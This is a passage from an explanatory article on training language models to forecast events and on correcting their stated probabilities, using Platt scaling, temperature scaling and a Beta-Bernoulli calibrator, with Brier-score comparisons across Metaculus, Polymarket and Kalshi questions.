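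In a comparison of three rewards, rewarding accuracy alone led to confidence scores so poor that stating zero confidence every time would have been better. With the reward that Damani and colleagues used, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. Under that reward, an answer with a 5% chance of being right earns only 0.05², or 0.0025, on average, so training does little to encourage such answers. Adding another point for a correct answer raises this to 0.0525. "Unknown" answers then fell to about 4% of responses, and accuracy improved without making the confidence scores worse.

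Generated questions need careful checking. Over 40% of those that passed the earlier filters contained the answer, despite instructions to avoid this, and training on unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting. *FutureWorld* (2026) reduces the risk of such leaks by using open questions for training and waiting for their outcomes. Its forecasts improved over eight days of training.

Chandak and colleagues found that training on forecasts also improved calibration on factual and scientific questions. But forecasting skill does not always carry over to questions from new sources. Dai and colleagues tested OpenForecaster and the Qwen3-32B model from *Future-as-Label* on their Metaculus and Polymarket questions, and on 3,208 questions from Kalshi, another prediction market.

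| Model | Brier score, Metaculus and Polymarket | Brier score, Kalshi |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 0.185 | 0.258 |
| OpenForecaster | 0.157 | 0.244 |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.158 | 0.238 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on outcomes | 0.137 | 0.258 |

Both trained models did better than their starting points on the first set. On Kalshi, the trained 32-billion-parameter model did worse than its starting point and worse than a constant forecast of 50%. A model's record on one platform is therefore weak evidence of how it will do on another, even when the questions on both are about real events.

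### Correcting forecasts after training

Anyone with a record of a model's forecasts and their outcomes can also correct new forecasts without changing the model. The simplest methods work on the log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)):

new log odds = A × old log odds + B

Temperature scaling sets B to 0 and fits only A, which is 1 divided by the temperature. Platt scaling fits both A and B by minimizing the log loss on past outcomes. Dai and colleagues used a version of Platt scaling that replaces the log odds on the right-hand side with the stated probability.

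The overconfident forecaster in the earlier example gave ten bills a 99% chance of passing and ten others a 1% chance. Seven bills in the first group passed, as did one in the second. Platt scaling with A = 0.33 and B = −0.68 changes the forecasts to 70% and 10%, which improves the Brier score from 0.196 to 0.150. No single temperature could make both corrections, because changing 99% to 70% requires a temperature of 5.4 and changing 1% to 10% requires 2.1. The AUC remains 0.81 because the order of the forecasts hasn't changed.

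Rescaling that preserves the order of a model's forecasts cannot correct a wrong ranking. Suppose a model gives ten budget bills a 90% chance and ten housing bills a 60% chance, but four budget bills and seven housing bills pass. The best such rescaling gives all twenty bills a 55% chance. The forecasts are then calibrated on average but no longer distinguish between the two kinds of bill. A negative value of A would put these two groups in the right order, but would also reverse every pair of forecasts that the model had ranked correctly.

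The correction also depends on having outcomes from similar questions. The values of A and B that worked for the twenty bills turn a forecast of 50% into 34%, because most of those bills failed. That would be a bad adjustment in a legislature that passes nearly every bill.

The Beta-Bernoulli calibrator, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2026, can correct two identical forecasts differently because its input includes the question as well as another model's stated probability. It uses the same small Llama model as before. If the other model gives both a budget bill and a housing bill a 60% chance of passing, the calibrator can lower one forecast and raise the other.

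The calibrator outputs a distribution over possible values of the event's probability, built from Beta distributions. A Beta distribution has two parameters, α and β, and its mean, α / (α + β), serves as the corrected forecast. Outcomes alone can't determine how wide the distribution should be. Beta(3, 2) is much wider than Beta(30, 20), but both have a mean of 0.6 and therefore the same log loss. To learn the width, the calibrator also trains on human forecasts, using the spread of individual forecasts on Metaculus and of prices over time on Polymarket.

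This width is meant to represent uncertainty about the chance itself, unlike the spread over number tokens in ConfTuner. Dai and colleagues found that wider distributions went with larger forecasting errors, and that models' stated confidence in their forecasts was a much less reliable guide to those errors.

The table shows the results for Qwen3-32B's stated probabilities. The researchers fitted both corrections using only Metaculus and Polymarket questions.

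| Correction | Brier score, Metaculus and Polymarket | Calibration error | AUC | Brier score, Kalshi | Calibration error, Kalshi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.158 | 0.111 | 0.661 | 0.238 | 0.097 |
| Platt scaling | 0.142 | 0.079 | 0.661 | 0.251 | 0.148 |
| Beta-Bernoulli calibrator | 0.133 | 0.046 | 0.686 | 0.228 | 0.059 |

Platt scaling improved forecasts on the platforms that supplied its data but worsened them on Kalshi. The calibrator improved forecasts on those platforms and on Kalshi, and it slightly improved the ranking.

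Platt scaling captured most of the benefit for a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4. It improved the Brier score of the model's stated probabilities from 0.146 to 0.129, and the calibrator improved it to 0.125. Both methods need only the stated number, so they work with models whose token probabilities are unavailable. The average human forecast on the same questions scored 0.061, and closing that gap would take better information about the individual events.
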